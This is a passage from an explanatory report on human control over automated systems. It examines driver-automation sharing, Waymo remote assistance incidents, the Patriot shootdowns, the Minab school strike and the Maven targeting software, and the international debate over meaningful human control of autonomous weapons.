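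Abbink argues for sharing control with the automation as long as drivers remain responsible when it fails. He cites a simulator study in which a sensor failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had handed it over went off the road.

De Winter replies that such failures are rare and that keeping the driver involved also allows the driver to make mistakes. He uses another simulator experiment, on steering around a pedestrian, to estimate the number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99 per cent of them and into danger in the rest. Automation alone would have 10 collisions. Shared control would have 55 if the automation pushed the wheel strongly and 228 if it pushed weakly. He adds that automation alone would still do better even if it were wrong a quarter of the time.

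The third author, Petermeijer, thinks the answer depends on how complex the surroundings are. If the automation can warn the driver well in advance, trading control works. If nobody can predict the automation's limits, a driver with hands on the wheel can react sooner. This seems right and fits the earlier inequality, because an early warning lengthens *T* and having a hand already on the wheel shortens *n* and *a*.

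In De Winter's example, the drivers with the least control over the steering have the fewest collisions. A company might reasonably choose that arrangement, but it should not then describe the driver as the safeguard.

The choice between traded and shared control also affects what an investigator can find out afterwards. Under traded control, an investigator can tell from a log who was steering at each moment. Under shared control, the wheel's movement results from two forces, so the log has to record both. In the A300 at Nagoya, the first officer and the autopilot were acting at once, but without the feedback that shared control provides. The first officer could feel that the wheel was heavy, but not how far the autopilot had tilted the tailplane.

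### Driverless cars and their remote staff

Descriptions of robotaxis usually leave out the human instead. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, but staff in remote centres help when a car meets something unclear. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the car sends a request, an agent answers it, and the car's software can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, so they could not have been driving them all. Waymo says the agents do not continuously monitor the cars either.

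A remote agent's "advice" can still determine what a car does. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, in which nobody was hurt. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

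Here the software had formal control of the driving and moved the car, but the agent's answer seems to have determined what the car did. The car had stopped correctly by itself and moved off only after the agent answered wrongly. There was no obvious hurry, since the stationary car could have waited for a second opinion. Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, also passed the bus, so a person at the wheel might not have done better.

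*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, treats the incident as a reason to doubt the industry's assurances that its cars will ignore dangerous advice. One incident can't show how often cars follow such advice, and the figures that would help are not public. All seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. The companies also give these staff different powers, and Tesla lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

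A remote agent's role can change within a single incident. In Santa Monica, according to the NTSB, a Waymo braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The agent helped decide where the car waited for the police but had no part in the braking, which was over too quickly for the car to send the agent a question and get an answer.

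Remote help also depends on the car recognising that it needs help. In another case of silent automation, in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs" into freeway construction zones on six occasions, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Nothing prompts a car to send a question about a closure it has not recognised, so the agents, hundreds of miles away, would probably have learned of the problem too late to help.

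Waymo paused its freeway rides in May. It began to bring them back in late July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo replied that the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

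Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other cities but kept running on ordinary streets. It recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of the San Francisco encounter in which an officer swerves in front of the car to make it slow down. The officer had formal authority over the traffic but apparently had no quicker way to control this car. The Department of Motor Vehicles had no influence over the encounter, but it could take every driverless Waymo off the state's freeways. It wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back.

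Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Uber's operator in Tempe had the same role. The control Waymo's specialists have will depend on whether they are watching the road when a car misses a closure sign and how many seconds they have before it reaches the cones.

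## Trace a military targeting decision back to its sources

Someone approving a missile strike on a building may have little more than seconds to decide, but other people may have spent years putting that building on a target list. An investigator who looks only at the approval will miss most of the decisions behind it.

The last human approval is still a good place to start, because it is usually the easiest to identify. From there the investigator works backwards:

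1. *Approval*: who said yes, what did they see, and what would have happened if they had said no?
2. *Recommendation*: who or what proposed this target?
3. *Database*: where did the description of the target come from, how old was it, and who could correct it?
4. *Staffing*: whose job was it to check, and how many of them were there?
5. *Tempo*: how many decisions did these people face, and who set the pace?
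6. *Orders*: who decided what the operation was for and which risks to accept?

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at the hostile ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

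The Patriot's software classifies each object by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. Narrower criteria, based on what Iraq had, might have excluded the Tornado.

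The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could check the object with a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The software already counted the lack of an answer as a sign of a hostile missile, so this check gave the crew almost no independent evidence. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the airspace.

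The crew had control in the strict sense because they could have held fire, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. But the crew believed a missile was coming towards them, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Other people had already chosen the criteria, the training and the shipping schedule.

In the second shootdown, the person in charge may not have meant to fire. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes the incident in his book *Army of None* (2018). Patriot operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer directing them ordered a battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. This was a mode error like those in airline cockpits.

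A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. That level of automation and trust would suit a heavy missile attack, but the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on one sortie in 10,000, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

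The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also warned against assuming that military systems routinely share information, and wrote that "we are a long way from that vision".

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for decades, was more doubtful that adding human involvement would help by itself. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. This seems right for the Tornado, because a second approval button would have added a step without helping the crew tell when the software was wrong.

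### Lavender and the twenty-second check

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that Israel's army was using a system called Lavender in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that early in the war an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One called himself "a stamp of approval". The officers put Lavender's error rate at about 10 per cent.

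The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts conflict over what Lavender did, but the army's description of its rules and the officers' description of their practice could both be accurate. If the officers are right, a longer check would not have helped much, because checking that a target is male does not show whether he is the wrong man.

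### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 dead, though some news organisations cite state media for a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

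The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials have told several news organisations that the missiles were American. A UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. An investigator therefore has to explain why somebody chose this building rather than why a missile missed another one.

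The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected its report.

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released its own investigation by 26 November. Most of what is known about the targeting comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts are not always consistent.

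**Approval.** Under US doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target. CNN's sources said that senior commanders approved strikes in Iran, including this one, despite warnings in their databases that the intelligence was badly out of date. According to Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, they did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the platform staff used to develop targets included alerts to recheck old intelligence.

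If this is right, the commanders had control over the strike, because even without knowing that the building was a school, they could have held back any target with an old entry until someone had looked at it again. How much of a burden that would have been depends on how many targets carried a warning, and that number is not in the sources.

Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Maven combines imagery with other intelligence and lets staff plan strikes in the same program. According to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), officials told Bloomberg that staff had put the Minab site into Maven with other candidates and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

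Maven also used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude suggested this particular site.

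The US target database still listed the school's site as military. The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, but satellite images show that it was walled off from the base in 2016 and given a separate street entrance (Human Rights Watch, 2026). An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

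In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to that database. A US official told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school, but the people developing targets did not know this (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Twenty-one years before the strike, the Defense Science Board had warned about systems that do not share information.

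Staff had several later chances to correct the entry. Senator Tim Kaine wrote in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target (Kaine 2026). According to The Decoder, the New York Times reported that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it was about a year newer than the image that shows the playground, and could have raised doubts if someone had examined it closely. Old imagery may therefore be only part of the explanation.

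Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Its former branch chief, Wes Bryant, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

Torpey reports that the Defense Department's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody on any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

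**Orders.** The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening assault. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing followed naturally from the staff cuts and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. This is one person's judgement and would be hard to prove for a single strike. But orders from above determined how many targets the commanders needed on the first day and how many people were left to check them.

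### One target every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they hit one about every

86,400 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds

The 86-second figure is the average gap between targets, so it doesn't show how long anyone had to review the school. Many people can review targets at once, and they can start well before the first strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) explains that the US had probably put the compound on a list it had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would normally look at such targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

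Suppose 100 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each spent 12 hours reviewing their share. They would have 72 minutes for each target. If a single commander instead approved all 1,000 in one day, that commander would have at most 86 seconds for each, even working 24 hours without a break. Both arrangements would produce the same rate of strikes, so to work out the review time, an investigator needs to know how many people worked on each stage, for how long, and how many targets they handled.

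Staffing can limit the review of targets more than the speed at which the list is prepared. If Central Command's one remaining civilian-harm specialist had spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the work would have taken 167 hours, or about two weeks of 12-hour days. The earlier team of ten could have finished it with 17 hours of work each. Preparing the list more slowly would have helped the specialist, and so would restoring the team.

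The pace still mattered. Bloomberg's sources said it left less time for additional confirmation, and Maven had cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review the intelligence and that "mistakes will be made". A person can control a strike only if they can notice a problem, understand it and act before the missile is launched. Faster planning may leave them less time to do this, even if their formal authority stays the same.

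The Patriot crew had to decide before the apparent missile could strike. At Minab, the United States chose when to attack, and the building would still have been there a day later. Some targets that morning could move, including Iran's leaders, and waiting might have meant losing them. Delay made much more sense for a fixed site with an old database entry. Where commanders set the pace themselves, an investigator should trace that decision too, and ask who could have slowed the pace and for which targets.

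### How everyone could leave the check to someone else

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, according to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation. It is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

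Other parties could have made similar assumptions. According to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer, officers are supposed to verify older Defense Intelligence Agency data against data from another agency, which analyses satellite imagery. The people who kept the database could therefore have expected a later check, while those preparing the strike could have seen an entry that had already passed several reviews.

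In the table's last column, only the entry about reliance on Maven comes from officials' accounts of what people believed. The other entries are plausible reconstructions.

| Party | What it could have done | Who else it could expect to check |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst in 2019 | Tell the people who kept the target database | Whoever read the analyst's notes |
| Keepers of the database | Correct the entry | Officers preparing a strike |
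| Target developers | Look at newer imagery or search for the site online | Earlier reviewers and Maven |
| Commanders | Hold back targets with old entries | Target developers and military lawyers |
| Civilian-harm staff | Compare the targets with a list of schools | Target developers, who chose the sites |
| Palantir | Make Maven flag old or contradictory records | The government, which supplied the data |

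A chart of this process would show several safeguards, but they protect people only if someone actually carries them out. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries are dangerously out of date, and that each check catches 70 per cent of such errors. If four people check every entry independently, the number of errors that gets through is

20 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.16

If three of them assume the fourth has done it, six errors get through. The four people hold the same formal authority in both cases.

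Another process, called target vetting, checked the accuracy of the intelligence, but it was optional. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command started it. Because vetting was optional, people could easily have left it to someone else. If nobody was responsible for ordering it, an investigator could find that the intelligence went unchecked even though everyone followed the rules.

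### Humans, AI or both

Officials and reporters have given three different explanations of who or what was behind the strike.

In March, Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI. Albergotti reported that analysts had missed changes in satellite imagery and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in more information than people.

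In September, officials involved in the Pentagon investigation described bad intelligence, outdated imagery and too much reliance on Maven to Bloomberg. Their involvement gives their account some weight, but outsiders can't compare it with the report, which hasn't been released.

The third explanation is that humans made the decision. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped "our leaders" decide faster than the enemy could react. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike.

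All three can be true, because they concern different steps. People left the old entry in the database, staff trusted Maven to catch problems it did not check for, and commanders approved the strike. Palantir's defence might also be true. Maven, like MCAS in the 737 MAX, may have worked as its makers intended but received false data.

If Bloomberg's sources are right about Maven, AI played some part in the strike, and Semafor's headline is wrong if taken to mean that it played none. Humans made the final decision, but that doesn't rule out AI influence, since a commander may approve a target because the system recommended it and staff believed the system had checked it.

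The reports about warnings are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources said commanders ignored alerts about old intelligence, while Bloomberg's said staff wrongly expected Maven to raise such alerts. Perhaps the alerts were in a different program, or the commanders saw warnings that other staff did not. The difference matters for control because a commander who overrides a warning has made a choice, whereas someone who sees no warning may assume that nothing is wrong.

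Nobody has publicly shown what would have happened without Maven. The compound was probably on a target list already, so commanders might have struck it anyway. A slower process might also have delayed the strike until after the first day, or given a reviewer time to look up the compound. The Pentagon could narrow this down by showing where the compound ranked before and after it went into Maven, and who looked at it in between.

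### More checking for the software

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies and reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these features had already caught some anomalies. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps. That comparison could well have flagged the school in Minab.

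This is a sensible fix, since people had apparently failed to make these comparisons for years. But it also gives staff more reason to expect Maven to find stale records, and that expectation was part of the problem. If they check less as a result, the software will have to catch errors that only people were likely to notice before. A new clinic missing from every map might then get through.

The Pentagon can limit this risk by assigning a named person to act on each flag, with the time and authority to remove the target. It could also test the combined process with planted errors, such as known schools labeled as military sites. In addition, it could hide Maven's flags from some reviewers to see whether they still check for themselves.

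Real strikes also provide evidence, if somebody collects it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, the third of which brings together all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered that stage for Minab. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. Central Command had allowed only a handful of officers to see the findings from that investigation's interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

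## Apply the tests of meaningful human control over weapons

Tracing the events that led to the Minab strike shows who could have stopped it. Judging whether those people had as much control as anyone should have before firing a missile also requires a standard. Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and governments have argued about *meaningful human control*, a standard that requires people to keep real, not merely nominal, control over the use of force. They developed it for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but it also applies fairly well to a commander who approves a machine's recommendations.

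### Why a human in the loop was not enough

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group that took its name from a treaty rule obliging states to review new weapons. In 2013 the British government promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 replied that this meant little until the government explained what sort of control it had in mind. The group wanted meaningful human control over each individual attack, which would require:

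- *Information*: the operator and the planners know about the target area, why somebody or something proposed this target, and what the weapon will probably do there.
- *Action*: a person has to do something to start the attack.
- *Accountability*: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

Having a human in the loop guarantees only that a person takes the action. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes described a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clearly understanding what is happening. They did not count this as control, even though the weapon cannot fire without that person.

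The political scientist Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre set out three conditions of their own in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The military must have designed and tested the weapon, and trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

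An operator can't meet the last condition alone, because other people design the weapon and run the training. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made a conscious decision, but arguably lacked adequate information and training. Horowitz and Scharre also warned against setting a standard that most existing weapons would fail. Soldiers have long fired weapons they could not call back, for example.

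### Tracking and tracing

It is not obvious what it means to control a weapon that nobody can call back. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, offers an answer based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control their actions if the way they decide to act is their own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has this kind of control even when no child does.

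Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory into two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts around it that bear on those reasons.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects.

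A hypothetical air-defence battery protects a port. Its radar detects incoming missiles 12 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, they arrive 40 seconds later, so the battery fires by itself once the crew switch it on. The navy gave the manufacturer its reasons for holding fire: the target might be an airliner, or the wreckage might fall on the ferry terminal.

An investigator can test tracking by changing one fact at a time in a simulation. The battery passes this test because it holds fire when an airliner replaces the missile, and when a ferry is at the terminal, it waits to fire until the wreckage would fall in open water.

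It fails on tracing, which requires one person who both understands the battery and knows that they may have to answer for what it does. The engineers who wrote the rule about wreckage understand the battery thoroughly, but they don't know that the navy moved it to this port, and it has never occurred to them that they might have to answer for what it does there. The duty officer knows that she will have to answer for it, but her training covered only starting the battery and reporting faults, and she believes it waits for her approval before firing.

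The navy can fix this by training the officer properly. Suppose it does, and a nearby airfield then opens a route for air ambulances that fly low and fast. The battery has no data on the route and would treat an ambulance as a missile, so it fails the tracking test. The case now passes the tracing test, because the officer understands how the battery would respond and knows she would be responsible.

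She could switch the battery off, though. Tracking is a condition on the whole arrangement, including the people in it, so the arrangement would again respond to the right reasons if she would reliably switch the battery off whenever an ambulance was due.

This makes tracking similar to the older idea of control in cognitive systems engineering, in which a human and a machine are in control together if the whole system behaves as it should. Tracking has the same weakness, because a system can respond to all the right reasons without anyone in it understanding how. Tracing partly fixes this by requiring a particular person who understands the system. But that person may still be unable to stop a given shot, so a weapon could meet both conditions even though nobody controlled that shot in the strict sense.

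It is debatable whether that should count as enough. No officer could judge each missile well in 40 seconds, and a rule the navy has thought about for months may protect the ferry passengers better than the officer's reflexes. But the simulation covers only the reasons somebody thought to list, and nobody had listed air ambulances. The word "relevant" also doesn't specify whose reasons count. The navy may care more about the port's fuel tanks than nearby residents do.

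### Four properties for designers

Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the philosophy into guidance for engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2022). They proposed four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

1. The designers spell out where and when the system may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds, and the AI stays within those limits.
2. The people and the AI have suitable and compatible pictures of the situation and of each other.
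3. People have the ability and authority to control the system in proportion to the responsibility they carry.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The untrained duty officer fails on the second property because she thinks the battery waits for her. She also fails on the third because she is responsible for every shot but can only switch the whole battery on or off. In 1985, Woods made much the same complaint about the computer consultant. The navy could satisfy the fourth property by keeping a log that connects each shot to the person who switched the battery on and the people who approved its rules.

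These properties give a designer more guidance than "tracking" does, but they don't specify how much ability a given responsibility requires. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every fact about the battery and still disagree about whether it passes.

### Control spread across a targeting process

All these tests can mislead if an investigator applies them only to the last person to act before the explosion. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argued in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate had focused too much on the operator and the weapon. A planned NATO strike goes through a cycle in which commanders set objectives, staff develop targets, specialists match weapons to them, a commander decides and assigns forces, crews plan and fly the mission, and others assess the results.

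A pilot may then drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that someone else supplied, without ever seeing the target. Whether humans had meaningful control over the strike also depends on the analysts who identified the building, the specialists who estimated the harm to civilians and the commander who accepted that estimate. Someone who looked only at the cockpit would overlook these people, and might conclude that nobody was in meaningful control because the pilot knew so little about the building, or that control was sufficient because a human released the bomb.

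This is the best argument for a wide unit of analysis. Control over the strike is spread across the process, and much of it is exercised before anyone boards an aircraft, so the pilot's presence matters less than it seems to. Control might change little if an autonomous aircraft flew to the same coordinates in the pilot's place, but a great deal if software chose the buildings, even with a pilot in every cockpit.

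Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts's *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) gives reasons to be less comfortable with existing practice. They studied 28 air-defence systems and several cases in which such systems shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. Militaries have used automated functions in air defence for decades, and Bode and Watts found that operators had gradually become supervisors who often could not understand how the system reached its assessment, lacked a good picture of the situation and had very little time.

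According to Bode and Watts, militaries made this reduced role normal by using the systems, and so set an unspoken standard for how much human control is acceptable. The role was not approved through a treaty or public debate.

The shootdowns are weaker evidence than the systems' long history, because they are selected failures and automation did not always cause them. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Better software might not have saved the airliner, and giving the crew more authority would not have. But the point about standards holds whether the crew or the automation made the mistake. If people judge a new weapon by what air-defence crews already do, a crew that can barely intervene will seem normal to them.

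### Whether anyone controls a distributed process

Ekelhof's list of participants shows that many people shape a strike, but it doesn't show that any of them could have changed the strike in response to a given reason.

Suppose analysts last look at images of an arms depot 36 hours before a planned strike. Twenty hours before the strike, a family moves into the depot. A commander approves the strike 12 hours before it, and a pilot can abort until the moment of release. The commander and the pilot can both still call off the attack, but neither has any way to learn about the family. The analysts could have spotted the family, but they have already finished looking. Each participant controls part of the process, but none of them can respond to the family's arrival.

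If the military has someone check new images an hour before the weapon's release, with a direct line to the pilot, somebody can respond to what the images show. The process still involves many people, and the pilot knows no more than before. As in the cockpit accidents, time is short, and at least one person has to be able to act before it runs out.

When control is distributed, someone therefore still has it if, for each serious reason to hold fire, the military can name a person who would learn of it in time and could act on it. Nobody can list all these reasons in advance, but some are obvious, such as civilians moving in, a building changing its use or friendly forces arriving. The failure at Minab differed in kind from the one at the depot, because several people at Minab could apparently have acted on the old database entry.

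### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". Its main policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2012, updated January 2023), instead requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This differs from Article 36's demand because judgement can come well before an attack and need not include the power to stop it. In the invented port, an admiral who studies the air traffic and decides when to switch on the battery is exercising judgement over the use of force, even though nobody can stop a particular shot. Article 36 called for control over individual attacks, so it would first ask whether a month of automatic firing counts as one attack.

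The US sentence is also about what the weapon's design allows. A weapon may allow plenty of judgement even when its crew approves every target within a second. Other parts of the directive call for testing and training, which should help, but this sentence doesn't require anyone to show how the crew behaves.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. This is reasonable, since a crew facing a salvo of missiles has less time to deliberate than a committee planning a raid. But Bode and Watts's finding makes the word riskier than it sounds. If officials judge what is appropriate by what crews normally do, and crews normally do less each decade, the same sentence will permit less and less human involvement.

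The policy may soon change. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the policy within 90 days, and that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September.

### The draft before the UN experts

Diplomats in Geneva have worked on the same problem for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) to agree on the elements of an "instrument", which could be a binding treaty or something weaker.

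The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), did not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". Its formula was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states needed in order to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. States "should ensure" this by several measures:

- A human in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
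- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- The weapon operates within a defined perimeter and against military objects only.

Most of these are limits that people set beforehand. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that shut itself down after an hour would satisfy that measure even if nobody could switch it off. The draft did not strictly require that a person be able to intervene during an attack.

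Some observers wanted a stronger text. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that in January 2026 one delegation called for a ban on systems that do not allow for meaningful human control or the draft's version of it.

### Changing the order of three words

At the experts' last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". Delegates argued at length about this seemingly stylistic change, and the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is the clearest record of what they disagreed about.

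Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest "ongoing human control over the operation of the system". It argued that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its settings, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order, because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, in its view.

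Pakistan objected that if "human" described only "judgement" and not "control", readers might think "a machine could control itself". It pointed out that only people limit the area, set the target profile or keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) had likewise urged the experts to attach "human" to both words.

A more practical dispute was about when people must exercise control. The chair's new text allowed them to exercise it directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the weapon's use would be lawful, given the attack's anticipated effects. Pakistan warned that a state could meet this requirement by making the determination in good faith beforehand, even if it couldn't restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements and to reassess when circumstances changed.

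Singapore responded with the example of air defence. It took an Irish proposal that people keep that capacity throughout the operation to imply constant human control. It argued that threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for any human to intervene meaningfully. This fairly describes many air defence batteries. It is also close to what Bode and Watts had warned about, because Singapore was using the limits of an existing kind of weapon as a reason not to adopt a stricter rule for all weapons.

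Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, but that when the law requires a judgement, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. This seems the better reading. The duty officer would have to be able to switch the battery off when the air ambulances begin to fly, but she wouldn't have to approve each shot.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position. It told the meeting that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. It regarded the listed measures as a minimum, whereas Israel wanted to present them as examples that states could use "where appropriate".

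### What the experts adopted

On the afternoon of 4 September, the chair put on record how the group understood its definition of these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, the definition depends on "what a system is capable of doing", not on its designers' purpose. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation selected by personnel and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon can still fall within the definition when personnel set only the class. This distinction helps an investigator because it treats choosing "tanks" and choosing five particular tanks as different decisions.

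The chair then proposed to "stop the clock" and resume at 7.30 that evening. The group adopted its final report by consensus. The official date of adoption is 4 September, but Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday the 5th.

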